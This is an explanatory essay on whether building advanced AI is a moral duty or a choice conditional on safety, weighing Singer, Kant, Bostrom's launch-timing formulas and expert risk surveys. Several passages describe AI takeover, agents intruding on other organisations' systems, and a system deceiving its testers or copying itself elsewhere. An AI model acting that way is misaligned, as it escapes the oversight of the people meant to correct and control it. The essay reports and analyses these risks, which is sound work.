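# Is Building Advanced AI a Moral Duty, or a Choice That Must Be Made Safely?

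## What does it mean to ask whether advanced AI must be built?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, are trying to build it. Some of them also want to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Some people think building advanced AI is a moral duty because it could prevent deaths and end poverty. Others think nobody has to build it, and that anyone who chooses to must first make it safe. Still others want governments to ban it.

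Part of this dispute is about facts, such as how dangerous the technology is, and part is about ethics. A fair amount of it comes from people answering different questions, since "should we build it?" leaves open who "we" are, what "it" is and what kind of "should" the speaker means.

### Required, permissible and forbidden

Ana asks her neighbour Tom for a lift to the airport. Tom does nothing wrong whether he drives her or tells her to take the train, so driving her is permissible. Suppose instead that Ana is bleeding badly and no ambulance can reach her in time. Then Tom is required to drive her, and it would be wrong to refuse. But if Tom is drunk on the evening of Ana's flight, driving her to the airport is forbidden, even if he means well.

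Many philosophers call any act that is not wrong "permissible", including acts that are duties. A narrower sense, in which an act is neither wrong to do nor wrong to leave undone, suits this debate better because the dispute over a duty to build advanced AI is about whether not building it would be wrong.

The airport trip also involves a conditional duty, meaning one that applies only if Tom chooses to act. He doesn't have to drive Ana, but if he does, his brakes must work before he pulls out. The equivalent for AI is a safety precondition, a requirement that a developer must meet before development or release.

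People disagree about advanced AI partly because it looks like a mixture of these cases. Ana is bleeding, Tom has had three drinks, and there are other people on the road. Four positions are on offer:

- There is a duty to build: it would be wrong to leave advanced AI undeveloped.
- Building is permissible: nobody does wrong by developing advanced AI, and nobody does wrong by declining to.
- Building is permissible only if it is safe: nobody has to develop advanced AI, but whoever chooses to must meet a safety precondition.
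- Building is forbidden: it is wrong to develop advanced AI.

Actual proposals often combine elements of these positions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The proposal takes the form of a ban, but the conditions for lifting it make it a strict version of "only if it is safe", in which scientists and the public, rather than the builder, decide whether the conditions are met.

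*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty along similar lines and suggests the wait could last decades. If so, both "forbidden" and "only if it is safe" would rule out a company building superintelligence this year. But someone who would allow superintelligence once it is safe has a reason to fund, in the meantime, the research needed to make it safe, while someone who thinks building it is wrong in itself does not.

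David Klotz's *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) comes closer to an objection that safety research could not remove. Klotz locates the danger in general intelligence itself, whereas most worries about AI start from misalignment, the failure to give a system the goals its makers intended. He points out that horseshoe crabs, which lack general intelligence, have survived for more than 450 million years. Humans have been around for only about 300,000 and could already wipe themselves out. He therefore argues that even a well-aligned system would carry the same danger. The comparison is shaky because it sets one species against whole lineages and because the sample of generally intelligent species is tiny. Klotz argues only for a duty of caution and does not ask anyone to abandon AI research.

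### Who would have the duty, and to do what

A town may owe its residents a fire service, but it doesn't follow that a particular plumber in the town must buy a fire engine. The town's duty becomes the plumber's only if something else is true of him, for example that he signed a contract or is the only person near the fire with a hose.

Similarly, humanity may have a duty that no particular company has. Even if humanity ought to obtain the medicines that advanced AI could discover, that alone would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to supply them. Someone who claims that a company has this duty must also show that nobody else can supply the medicines, or that the company has taken on the task. It might also be permissible for humanity to build advanced AI slowly and jointly, but wrong for a particular company to build it in a hurry.

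States face another version of the question. Roussel and colleagues model two rival states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the states fear losing control of it enough, relative to the prize for winning, pausing is in each one's interest. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race, even though both may expect ruin. Between these two cases, each would prefer that both pause but worries that the other will cheat. The model shows how a course that is bad for everyone can still look sensible to each government, but it covers only self-interest and doesn't address what a state owes to anyone.

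In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work keeps up. An engineer can sign the statement and go back to work the next morning. Deciding what her employer or humanity should do doesn't settle whether it is morally permissible for her to keep doing that work.

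"Building" is just as vague. It can mean researching new methods, training a particular model, releasing it to the public, or pursuing superintelligence, and a person can consistently judge each one differently. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), a limit that some 2025 models had already exceeded. They would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and let people keep using today's AI.

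Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano stressed that he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board.

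### Whose lives count

Suppose a couple could have a child who would live happily, but they decide not to. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. The couple's decision is then no loss to the child, who never exists. On the impersonal view, possible good lives also count, so the world without the child lacks something of value.

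The difference becomes enormous when the subject is extinction. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. Holders of both views can accept that calculation, but those who hold the impersonal view would also count everyone who could have lived later, and that number could be far larger than eight billion.

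The choice of view also affects the case for building advanced AI. A patient who will die in 2030 without a new drug exists today. On the person-affecting view, such patients make up a large share of what is at stake, and they will die if advanced AI arrives too late to help them. On the impersonal view, their deaths matter just as much, but the possible future is so large that a delay of some years may seem a small loss if it makes that future more secure.

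### What AI can do, and what people fear from it

AI is already doing research. According to Constantin, Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can find and exploit flaws in real software. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Justin Hendrix, 2026) notes several incidents in 2026 in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems.

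The gravest fear is that people will lose control of AI. Scher and colleagues explain that an automated training process sets an AI model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and that nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. A system with the wrong goals and enough ability might permanently disempower humanity. It could kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

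Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports from Toronto on a lecture in which Christiano said that anyone who then tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

A criminal or a hostile state could misuse even an obedient AI by directing it to carry out cyberattacks or help design a biological weapon.

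The third worry is concentration of power. A government or a small group could use AI for surveillance, propaganda and policing on a scale that makes opposition hopeless. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts from May and June 2026, covered the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of these will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid.

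Scher and colleagues rank loss of control first among the risks of advanced AI because they think humanity could probably survive misuse and tyranny. That ranking is open to doubt because an existential catastrophe means either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and a dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow might qualify as the second.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

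In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published in TIME on October 3, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He said he was not claiming precision. He used the figure to convey that the basic disputes about AI safety remain open and will probably stay open until it is too late to change course.

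On November 16, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said the risk would be significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

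Other informed people give estimates very different from these. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the spread comes from whether people define "doom" as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but definitions can't plausibly account for a factor of ten thousand.

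Survey respondents at least all answer the same question. Tim Sandle (2026) reported on November 7, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the respondents in the newest survey of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can hold that policy view with quite different estimates of the danger.

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the best-known survey on the danger of advanced AI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked what probability the researchers gave to progress in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority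 gave very large numbers. Depending on the question's framing, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

The answer depends a good deal on whom one asks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked nearly the same question before an event on AI risk, gave a median answer in the range of 40% to 60%. People who attend such an event are not a random sample, and neither are people with careers in AI safety or AI development.

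The Forecasting Research Institute's experts considered a more concrete event, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. If AI remains only a capable assistant, the median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimate is 10% by 2100, but only 1% by 2030. The 1% estimate is hard to reconcile with Christiano's 10% for a single year. Part of the gap may exist because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity and because the experts answered before the autumn's rapid advances, but there is probably also a real disagreement.

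These figures are all judgements, not measured frequencies. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting cars and crashes, but nobody has a record of past superintelligences to count. It can still be reasonable to act on a judgement, and Irving argues that people will have to act before anything better is available. But a calculation based on a judgement is no more reliable than the judgement itself. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, assume that a state which races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, based largely on surveys of researchers, including the one from 2023. With a smaller figure, a state would have to consider catastrophe even worse before pausing became the better choice.

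## Is there a moral duty to build AI for the good it could do?

Most people who believe in a duty to build start from deaths that are happening already. Their reasoning resembles the case for pulling a drowning stranger out of a river:

1. Huge numbers of people are dying, or living in severe poverty, from causes that someone could prevent.
2. Advanced AI would save many of them.
3. We ought to prevent great harm when we can.
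4. So we ought to build advanced AI.

Much of this argument's appeal is that people can accept it without caring about the far future. But premise 3 leaves out what might be lost in the rescue, and premise 2 leaves open whether something less dangerous would save the same people.

### Who makes the argument

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the bluntest case for a duty in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them, had someone not prevented it from existing, is "a form of murder". He lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. The murder claim implies a duty. He also calls advancing technology one of the most virtuous things we can do, which is a weaker claim because an act can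 be virtuous without being a duty. For example, giving a kidney to a stranger is virtuous, but it isn't wrong to keep both.

The manifesto contains little argument for either claim. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, reported that Andreessen repeats the phrase "We believe" 113 times. The numbered premises fill in steps that Andreessen leaves out.

Later versions of the argument are more careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends speeding up AI because he expects it to benefit billions of people alive today, mainly through faster medical progress and greater prosperity. He sets aside effects over billions of years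 because he thinks nobody can predict them.

Barnett argues that if AI were delayed by a decade, nearly a billion people would die whom faster medical advances might have saved. That figure looks too high. By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die each day, or some 620 million in ten years, and AI would not save all of them. But Barnett's main comparison still holds with the lower figure. He objects to waiting a decade to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That cut would save 80 million of today's eight billion people in expectation, and AI would save more than that if it prevented one in seven of the 620 million deaths. He would accept a year's delay that cut the risk by ten points, so he doesn't think speed is a duty whatever the danger. Much of his confidence comes from two factual beliefs, that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely reduce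 the risk.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate existential risk. It adds that a pause might delay superintelligence almost indefinitely, because much of the progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart.

Concern for people alive today doesn't automatically favour building AI quickly. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, stands to gain from medicine that slows ageing, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He finds Bostrom's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

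### Which deaths could AI prevent?

People die for lack of help as well as for lack of knowledge. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) described at least nine million refugees from East Bengal who lacked food, shelter and medical care. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Saving them required no scientific discovery. The same is true of people who die today because a clinic has no antibiotics. If the world fails to deliver cheap cures, it isn't obvious why it would deliver expensive new ones.

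Andreessen would answer that technology makes help cheap. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to society. That is a good reason to expect AI's benefits to spread beyond its makers. But society includes many well-off customers, and the figure doesn't show how much of the value reaches people in a refugee camp.

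The rescue argument does better with diseases that no doctor can yet cure. AI already produces new results in mathematics, and it would be strange if it couldn't do so in biology, though how much it will achieve there is uncertain. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about general AI reach so far into the future that people can hardly check them now, and that venture capitalists present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. The paper also treats the feasibility of general AI as doubtful, which looks much less convincing after this year's progress. But a promised cure for ageing would still be hard to check, since it would take years or decades to show that even a real one worked. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which is a reason to examine his premises closely, though it doesn't make them false.

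### Would narrower AI do?

Premise 2 supports building *advanced* AI only if something less powerful wouldn't save the same people. Two of Andreessen's own examples weaken his case, because a car can learn to brake for pedestrians and software can learn to recognise friendly troops without matching people at most intellectual work.

Drug discovery has also started to supply evidence. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and the work did not require advanced AI. The drug gave encouraging results in a Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients. It has since moved on to Phase 3, the large, late-stage testing that regulators usually want to see before they approve a drug.

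Much of a drug trial is spent waiting. To learn what a drug does to patients' lungs over a year, doctors have to treat patients for a year, and more intelligence doesn't shorten that time. Advanced AI might pick better candidate drugs, so that fewer trials fail, or find early signs that predict how a patient will do. Perhaps a superintelligence could eventually simulate the human body well enough to replace some trials, but people would still need trials to check the simulation.

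This affects how much harm delay does, though less than it might seem to. Someone who dies next spring won't benefit from a drug that AI discovers tomorrow, so it is a mistake to count today's deaths as harm from slowing AI today. If slowing AI delays a cure from 2035 to 2036, the lives lost are those of people who die in that extra year. Fewer lives are lost where promising drugs are already waiting for money, patients and trial sites, because finding more candidates sooner mostly lengthens the queue.

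Defenders of general AI reasonably reply that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they needed industries that didn't exist yet, including large-scale liquid helium production. So an AI that only designs molecules may never cure ageing, whereas general-purpose agents could speed up everything that medicine relies on. These defenders add that the abilities that make such agents useful also make them dangerous. If they are right, narrower AI would save fewer people. But their argument also suggests that saving people with general AI would take longer, since somebody would first have to build the industries medicine needs.

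In *Our moral obligation toward future sentient AIs?*, the futurist David Wood (2024) suggests a middle course of developing powerful AI without autonomous will or fully general reasoning. He reports objections that such systems would be worse at tackling cancer and ageing, and that the missing features would emerge anyway. Wood offers the idea as a research project, and nobody yet knows whether it would work.

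After Andreessen published his manifesto, a writer for Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Current proposals mostly aim at the most capable general models, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep today's AI. Limiting general models would still slow medicine to the extent that medicine relies on them. Bostrom allows that effective anti-ageing treatments, whether from earlier forms of AI or from ordinary research, could justify launching superintelligence considerably later.

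None of this makes premise 2 false, but it does mean that the case for building advanced AI is better measured by how many more lives it would save than safer alternatives would, rather than by the total it would save. Only those additional lives would be gained by accepting the additional danger.

### What does Singer's principle require?

Premise 3 resembles Singer's principle but omits a condition. Singer argues that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance". Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because muddy clothes hardly matter compared with a child's life. Singer counts a sacrifice as comparable if we would cause something else comparably bad, do something wrong in itself, or fail to promote a comparable good.

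Now suppose the only way to reach the child is to open a sluice gate, which might flood the village downstream. Under Singer's principle, you have a duty to open it only if the danger to the village is small enough. The same condition applies to the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, so nobody can use Singer's principle to establish a duty to build first and deal with the risk afterwards.

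Singer also gives a weaker principle, which requires us to act only when we would sacrifice nothing morally significant. He thinks this is enough to show that affluent people ought to give to famine relief. But even a 1% chance of killing everyone is morally significant, so on the weaker principle anyone who puts the risk of AI that high has no duty to build it. The stronger principle could still support a duty to build, because a tiny chance of catastrophe might not be comparable to the deaths that AI would prevent. But the rescuer in Singer's drowning child example knows that his clothes will get muddy, while the harm from AI is uncertain, so anyone who applies the principle to AI has to add a way to weigh probabilities.

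The rest of Singer's definition matters too. Exposing people to a deadly risk without their consent may be wrong in itself, whatever the expected benefit. Money spent on AI could also do good elsewhere. Singer complained that Britain had given the refugees £14.75 million when its share of the unrecoverable development costs of Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million. Someone who shares that complaint would compare spending on data centres with what the same money could do for the poor directly.

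Singer's argument supports the case for building AI in one respect. He denies that distance or the presence of other possible rescuers weakens a duty to help, so a developer couldn't excuse itself by saying that the patients live far away or that rival companies are doing nothing. Others' contributions still matter because they change how much help is needed. His principle also requires a great deal besides building AI. He accepts that, as things stand, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering.

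### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

Suppose Tom runs Ana over and kills her. Now suppose he finds her already bleeding and could drive her to hospital, but goes home to watch football. Ana dies either way, but in the first case Tom creates the danger that kills her, and in the second he fails to remove a danger that already existed. Philosophers call this the difference between killing and letting die. Most people think killing is worse, other things being equal. They might despise Tom for watching football, but few would call him a murderer.

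On this view, if a company trains its next model more slowly and a cancer patient dies in the meantime, the cancer killed the patient, not the company. The company may still have acted wrongly, as Tom did by staying at home. So the distinction implies that the delay is not murder, but it doesn't settle whether there is a duty to build.

Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties provides a stronger objection to the claim that building AI is a moral duty. A perfect duty requires or forbids particular acts, and nobody may set it aside because it is inconvenient. Kant's example is the duty not to make a promise you don't intend to keep, and the duty not to murder is another. An imperfect duty requires us to adopt a goal, such as helping people in need, but leaves us some freedom in whom to help and how. A firm that makes vaccines instead of advanced AI has therefore met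 its imperfect duty to help, and it has not broken the perfect duty not to murder.

Many Kantians would add that this freedom doesn't apply when someone is drowning in front of you and you can easily save them. An AI developer is rarely in that position, because it doesn't know whom its system would save, whether the system would work, or whom it might harm.

A government that orders companies to stop is a harder case, since it does more than stand by. If a gunman keeps a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, we blame the gunman, and some opponents of a pause think a state that halts AI research by force is like the gunman. The comparison leaves out the state's reason for acting. Suppose Tom is driving Ana to hospital because she is bleeding, and a police officer stops him because he is drunk. The officer also prevents a rescue, but is no murderer, because Tom was endangering everyone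 else on the road. The decision would look much worse if Tom turned out to be sober, or if the officer could have driven Ana to hospital but didn't.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that killing is in itself worse than letting die. In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels argued for the same conclusion by imagining two men who will each inherit a fortune if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Jones seems as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. One can resist this conclusion, because such a vile motive might hide a difference that matters in other cases.

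Even if Rachels is right, his argument doesn't fully support Andreessen's charge of murder. Jones wants his cousin dead, whereas people who want to slow AI are usually trying to keep others alive. And if failing to save someone is as bad as killing, then most of us are killers too, including an investor who buys a yacht when he could have bought malaria nets, and "murder" would no longer single out the people who want to slow AI.

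A consistent consequentialist must also count the deaths AI could cause, which the Fortune writer asked about and Andreessen's accusation doesn't address. If slowing AI is murder when patients die waiting, then speeding it up is also murder when the result kills people who would have lived. Without a distinction between acts and omissions, we are left comparing numbers of deaths, and that comparison favours building AI only if the risk is low enough.

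### Do we owe it to possible AI minds to create them?

The rescue argument concerns people who already exist. Some people make a separate claim, that we would wrong AI itself by not making it sentient, meaning able to have experiences. Wood encountered this claim at a conference in 2024 and thinks it rests on a sleight of hand. He agrees that keeping a sentient AI as a slave would be wrong, but it doesn't follow that we wrong a non-sentient system by leaving it as it is. Such a system, like a thermostat, isn't deprived of anything by remaining non-sentient.

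On the person-affecting view, that is enough to show that we have no duty to create happy AI minds. Someone who holds the impersonal view could still think we have a reason to create them, and perhaps a duty. Wood denies that we have any such duty, but exposing one bad inference doesn't prove that we have none.

Sherri Conklin's *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?* (2023) explains how a utilitarian could arrive at a duty to build AI. Utilitarians want as much well-being in the world as possible and don't mind who enjoys it. A superbeneficiary, a term from Carl Shulman and Bostrom, is a being whose interests exceed a human's in quality or quantity. An AI might feel more intense pleasure than a human nervous system allows, or run so fast that it fits far more pleasure into an hour. AIs could also be copied, and a million that each enjoy life as much as a person does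 would add as much happiness as a million people. If we have a duty to maximise happiness, we seem to have a duty to make such beings, and possibly to neglect ourselves for their sake. Conklin thinks a Kantian would probably escape this conclusion, because Kantian duties concern beings who exist or are going to exist.

Conklin accepts that there may be some duty to create superbeneficiaries but argues that stronger reasons override it. She models her argument on a moderate form of anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. On the moderate view, people should have fewer children, perhaps only for a time, because climate change threatens humanity's survival. She argues that AI minds would similarly threaten themselves and us. Their hardware wears out quickly and needs metals that will eventually run out. Making and powering it damages the climate, and the resulting floods and fires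 could destroy the machines. She doubts that recycling would solve the problem, because people recycle even glass badly.

This is a weak basis for a moral prohibition. Cleaner energy and better recycling would remove most of the objection, and advanced AI might help with both. The parallel with human families also supports limiting the number of AIs more than banning them. Conklin replies that even a stable population of AIs would eventually use up its materials, only more slowly. But human lives end too, and a utilitarian would prefer a thousand happy years followed by a shortage to no happy years at all, provided humanity didn't die out too.

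### Must we avoid creating minds that could suffer?

Sander Beckers argues in *AAAI* that humanity should not try to create a conscious AI because it might suffer enormously. He addresses people who already believe that AI could be conscious and could become far more intelligent than humans. They seem to assume that if a machine can have a human mental property, it can have it to a far greater degree than we do. Beckers sees no reason to assume this for intelligence and deny it for suffering.

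That step is shaky, since nobody has shown that mental properties increase together. Beckers has a better argument, which assumes only that minds can be copied. Copying a mind may not produce any more intelligence, but copying a mind in agony doubles the amount of agony. He imagines a fairground attraction whose visitors take home a keychain containing a conscious copy of a murderer, which relives its execution every second for years. A software bug could cause suffering on a similar scale without anyone intending it or even noticing.

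Beckers argues that AI differs from other large projects that might lead to terrible suffering. Humanity can certainly avoid the suffering of conscious AI by never trying to build it, whereas no acceptable policy rules out extreme human suffering in the long run. He also doesn't think that AI's possible pleasures would make up for its possible pains, because he holds that preventing suffering matters more than creating pleasure. He argues that it would be wrong, for example, to press a button with an even chance of breaking a stranger's leg or healing someone else's.

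Beckers also denies that benefits to people could justify the risk. He sees no reason to think humans need AI to flourish, and he argues that if an AI's pain counts as much as ours, no feasible gain in human pleasure would compensate for suffering on such a scale. But he weighs the benefits against the worst that could happen to AI minds without considering how likely that is. And if a tiny chance of astronomical suffering is enough to forbid AI, the same reasoning should require us to build it for a tiny chance of preventing astronomical suffering elsewhere.

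Beckers would withdraw the conclusion if someone discovered a method that was certain to avoid such suffering. His argument applies only to conscious AI, not to a system that designs drugs and feels nothing. No one knows whether advanced AI could work without feeling anything. As Beckers points out, we don't yet understand how consciousness arises even in humans.

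## How much risk could the benefits justify?

The rescue argument supports building superintelligence only if the danger is low enough, and Andreessen never says how low that is. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how high the launch risk could be before launching became a bad bet for people now alive. Launch risk is the probability that deploying superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, which he assumes for his calculations would kill everyone at once. In his simplest calculation, the limit is 97%.

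The 97% figure comes from a choice between launching today and never launching, so he isn't recommending a launch at that level of risk. When waiting is possible, the acceptable risk is usually much lower, and it is lower still under assumptions at least as reasonable as his.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Critics sometimes compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because it implies a safe alternative. A person can avoid the danger of Russian roulette by not playing, but everyone alive today will eventually die if superintelligence is not built.

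He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small risk of dying each day that adds up. The operation could kill them, but if it works they gain many years in better health. A sensible patient would ask about the odds, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. For AI, waiting for the better surgeon means giving safety research time to lower the risk.

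Bostrom is right that doing nothing isn't safe. But the patient in his analogy has months to live, while the average person has about 40 years. A closer comparison would be a 35-year-old who feels fine but has a condition that will kill her at 75. If her doctor offered to operate now, with a one in five chance of killing her, she would want to know how long she could put it off. Everyone else on Earth would have the operation at the same time, so if it failed, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

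### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch risk is x, launching gives each person an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That beats 40 years as long as

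x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a launch risk of 96%, for example, the average is 56 years. The general version of the limit is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If they are equal, they cancel out and the limit is 97%. If life afterward is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

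The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33% (1 − 40/60). Better cancer drugs alone would probably add years, not centuries, because people would still age and die of something else.

### How long is it worth waiting?

A patient who can have the operation next year doesn't have to choose between today and never. Suppose safety research lowers the launch risk at a steady rate s, so that a risk of P falls by roughly s × P over the next year. Waiting for that year has a benefit and a cost:

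- The launch becomes less likely to kill everyone, so each person's chance of getting the 1,400 years goes up by s × P. People also get to live through the year itself.
- Some people die before the launch. Each person has a chance m₀ of dying during the year, and those who die lose a 1 − P chance of 1,400 more years.

It is worth waiting until the benefit shrinks to the size of the cost. Since 1,400 years is 1/m₁, that happens when

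s × P / m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − P) / m₁

Multiplying both sides by m₁ and solving for P gives the risk at which to stop waiting and launch:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Bostrom's appendix has a formula for the best launch date instead. With p₀ as today's launch risk, and s in place of his r, it is

t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

By that date the risk has fallen to p₀ × e^(−s × t*), which equals P*, so the two formulas agree. If safety research makes no progress, s is zero and P* is 97% again.

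If s = 10% a year, P* is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. If the risk is 50% today, another year of research cuts it by about five percentage points. That adds 70 years of life per person, while deaths during the year take away only about 17.5, so it is better to wait. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year adds about 15 years of life per person and takes away about 31, so waiting until the risk is that low would be a mistake. Getting from 50% to 19% takes about 9.5 years. Bostrom's table has 9.4 years because he treats 10% as the total drop over a year, which requires a slightly faster continuous rate.

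The waiting times below are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from the formula for P*.

| Yearly cut in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is 20% today | Wait if risk is 50% today | Wait if risk is 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

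It makes sense to delay launch the longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, it is worth waiting until the risk is very low, but that happens quickly. If research cuts a 50% risk by only 1% a year, waiting a year gains about eight years of life per person but loses 17.5, so there is no point in waiting.

On this model, someone who thinks the launch risk is 50%, and that safety research is making almost no progress, should launch at once. That is hard to accept. A team that can't reduce a 50% risk probably doesn't understand the system well enough to trust that estimate.

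The model also overstates how many people would die during a delay. At its death rate of 2.5% a year, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year. By Bostrom's own count, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8%. Most of them are old, and a typical 30-year-old can wait a decade at little risk. Putting 0.8% into the formula lowers the stopping point from 19% to about 6.5%. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait grows from 9.5 years to about 20. The 0.8% rate is somewhat too low, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but 9.5 years is still much too short.

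### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom lets the speed of safety research vary. Before superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their research. He therefore expects a burst of safety progress in the first weeks and months, followed by slower and slower gains.

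If he is right, the best time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely. The pause would often last some months or a few years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios he would speed up development to reach the productive period sooner.

However, Bostrom only assumes this burst of progress. It is plausible that researchers would learn a great deal from the real system, but also that a system able to deceive its testers or copy itself elsewhere would make those months the most dangerous of all. In that case, hurrying towards them would be a poor plan.

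### Impatience, caution and testing

People often care less about a benefit the longer they must wait for it, which economists express with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The 1,400-year life then counts as about 33 years and the 40-year life as about 18, so the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to 44%. In Bostrom's tables, someone who faces a 50% risk and no safety progress switches from launching immediately to never launching. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people also want the better life sooner.

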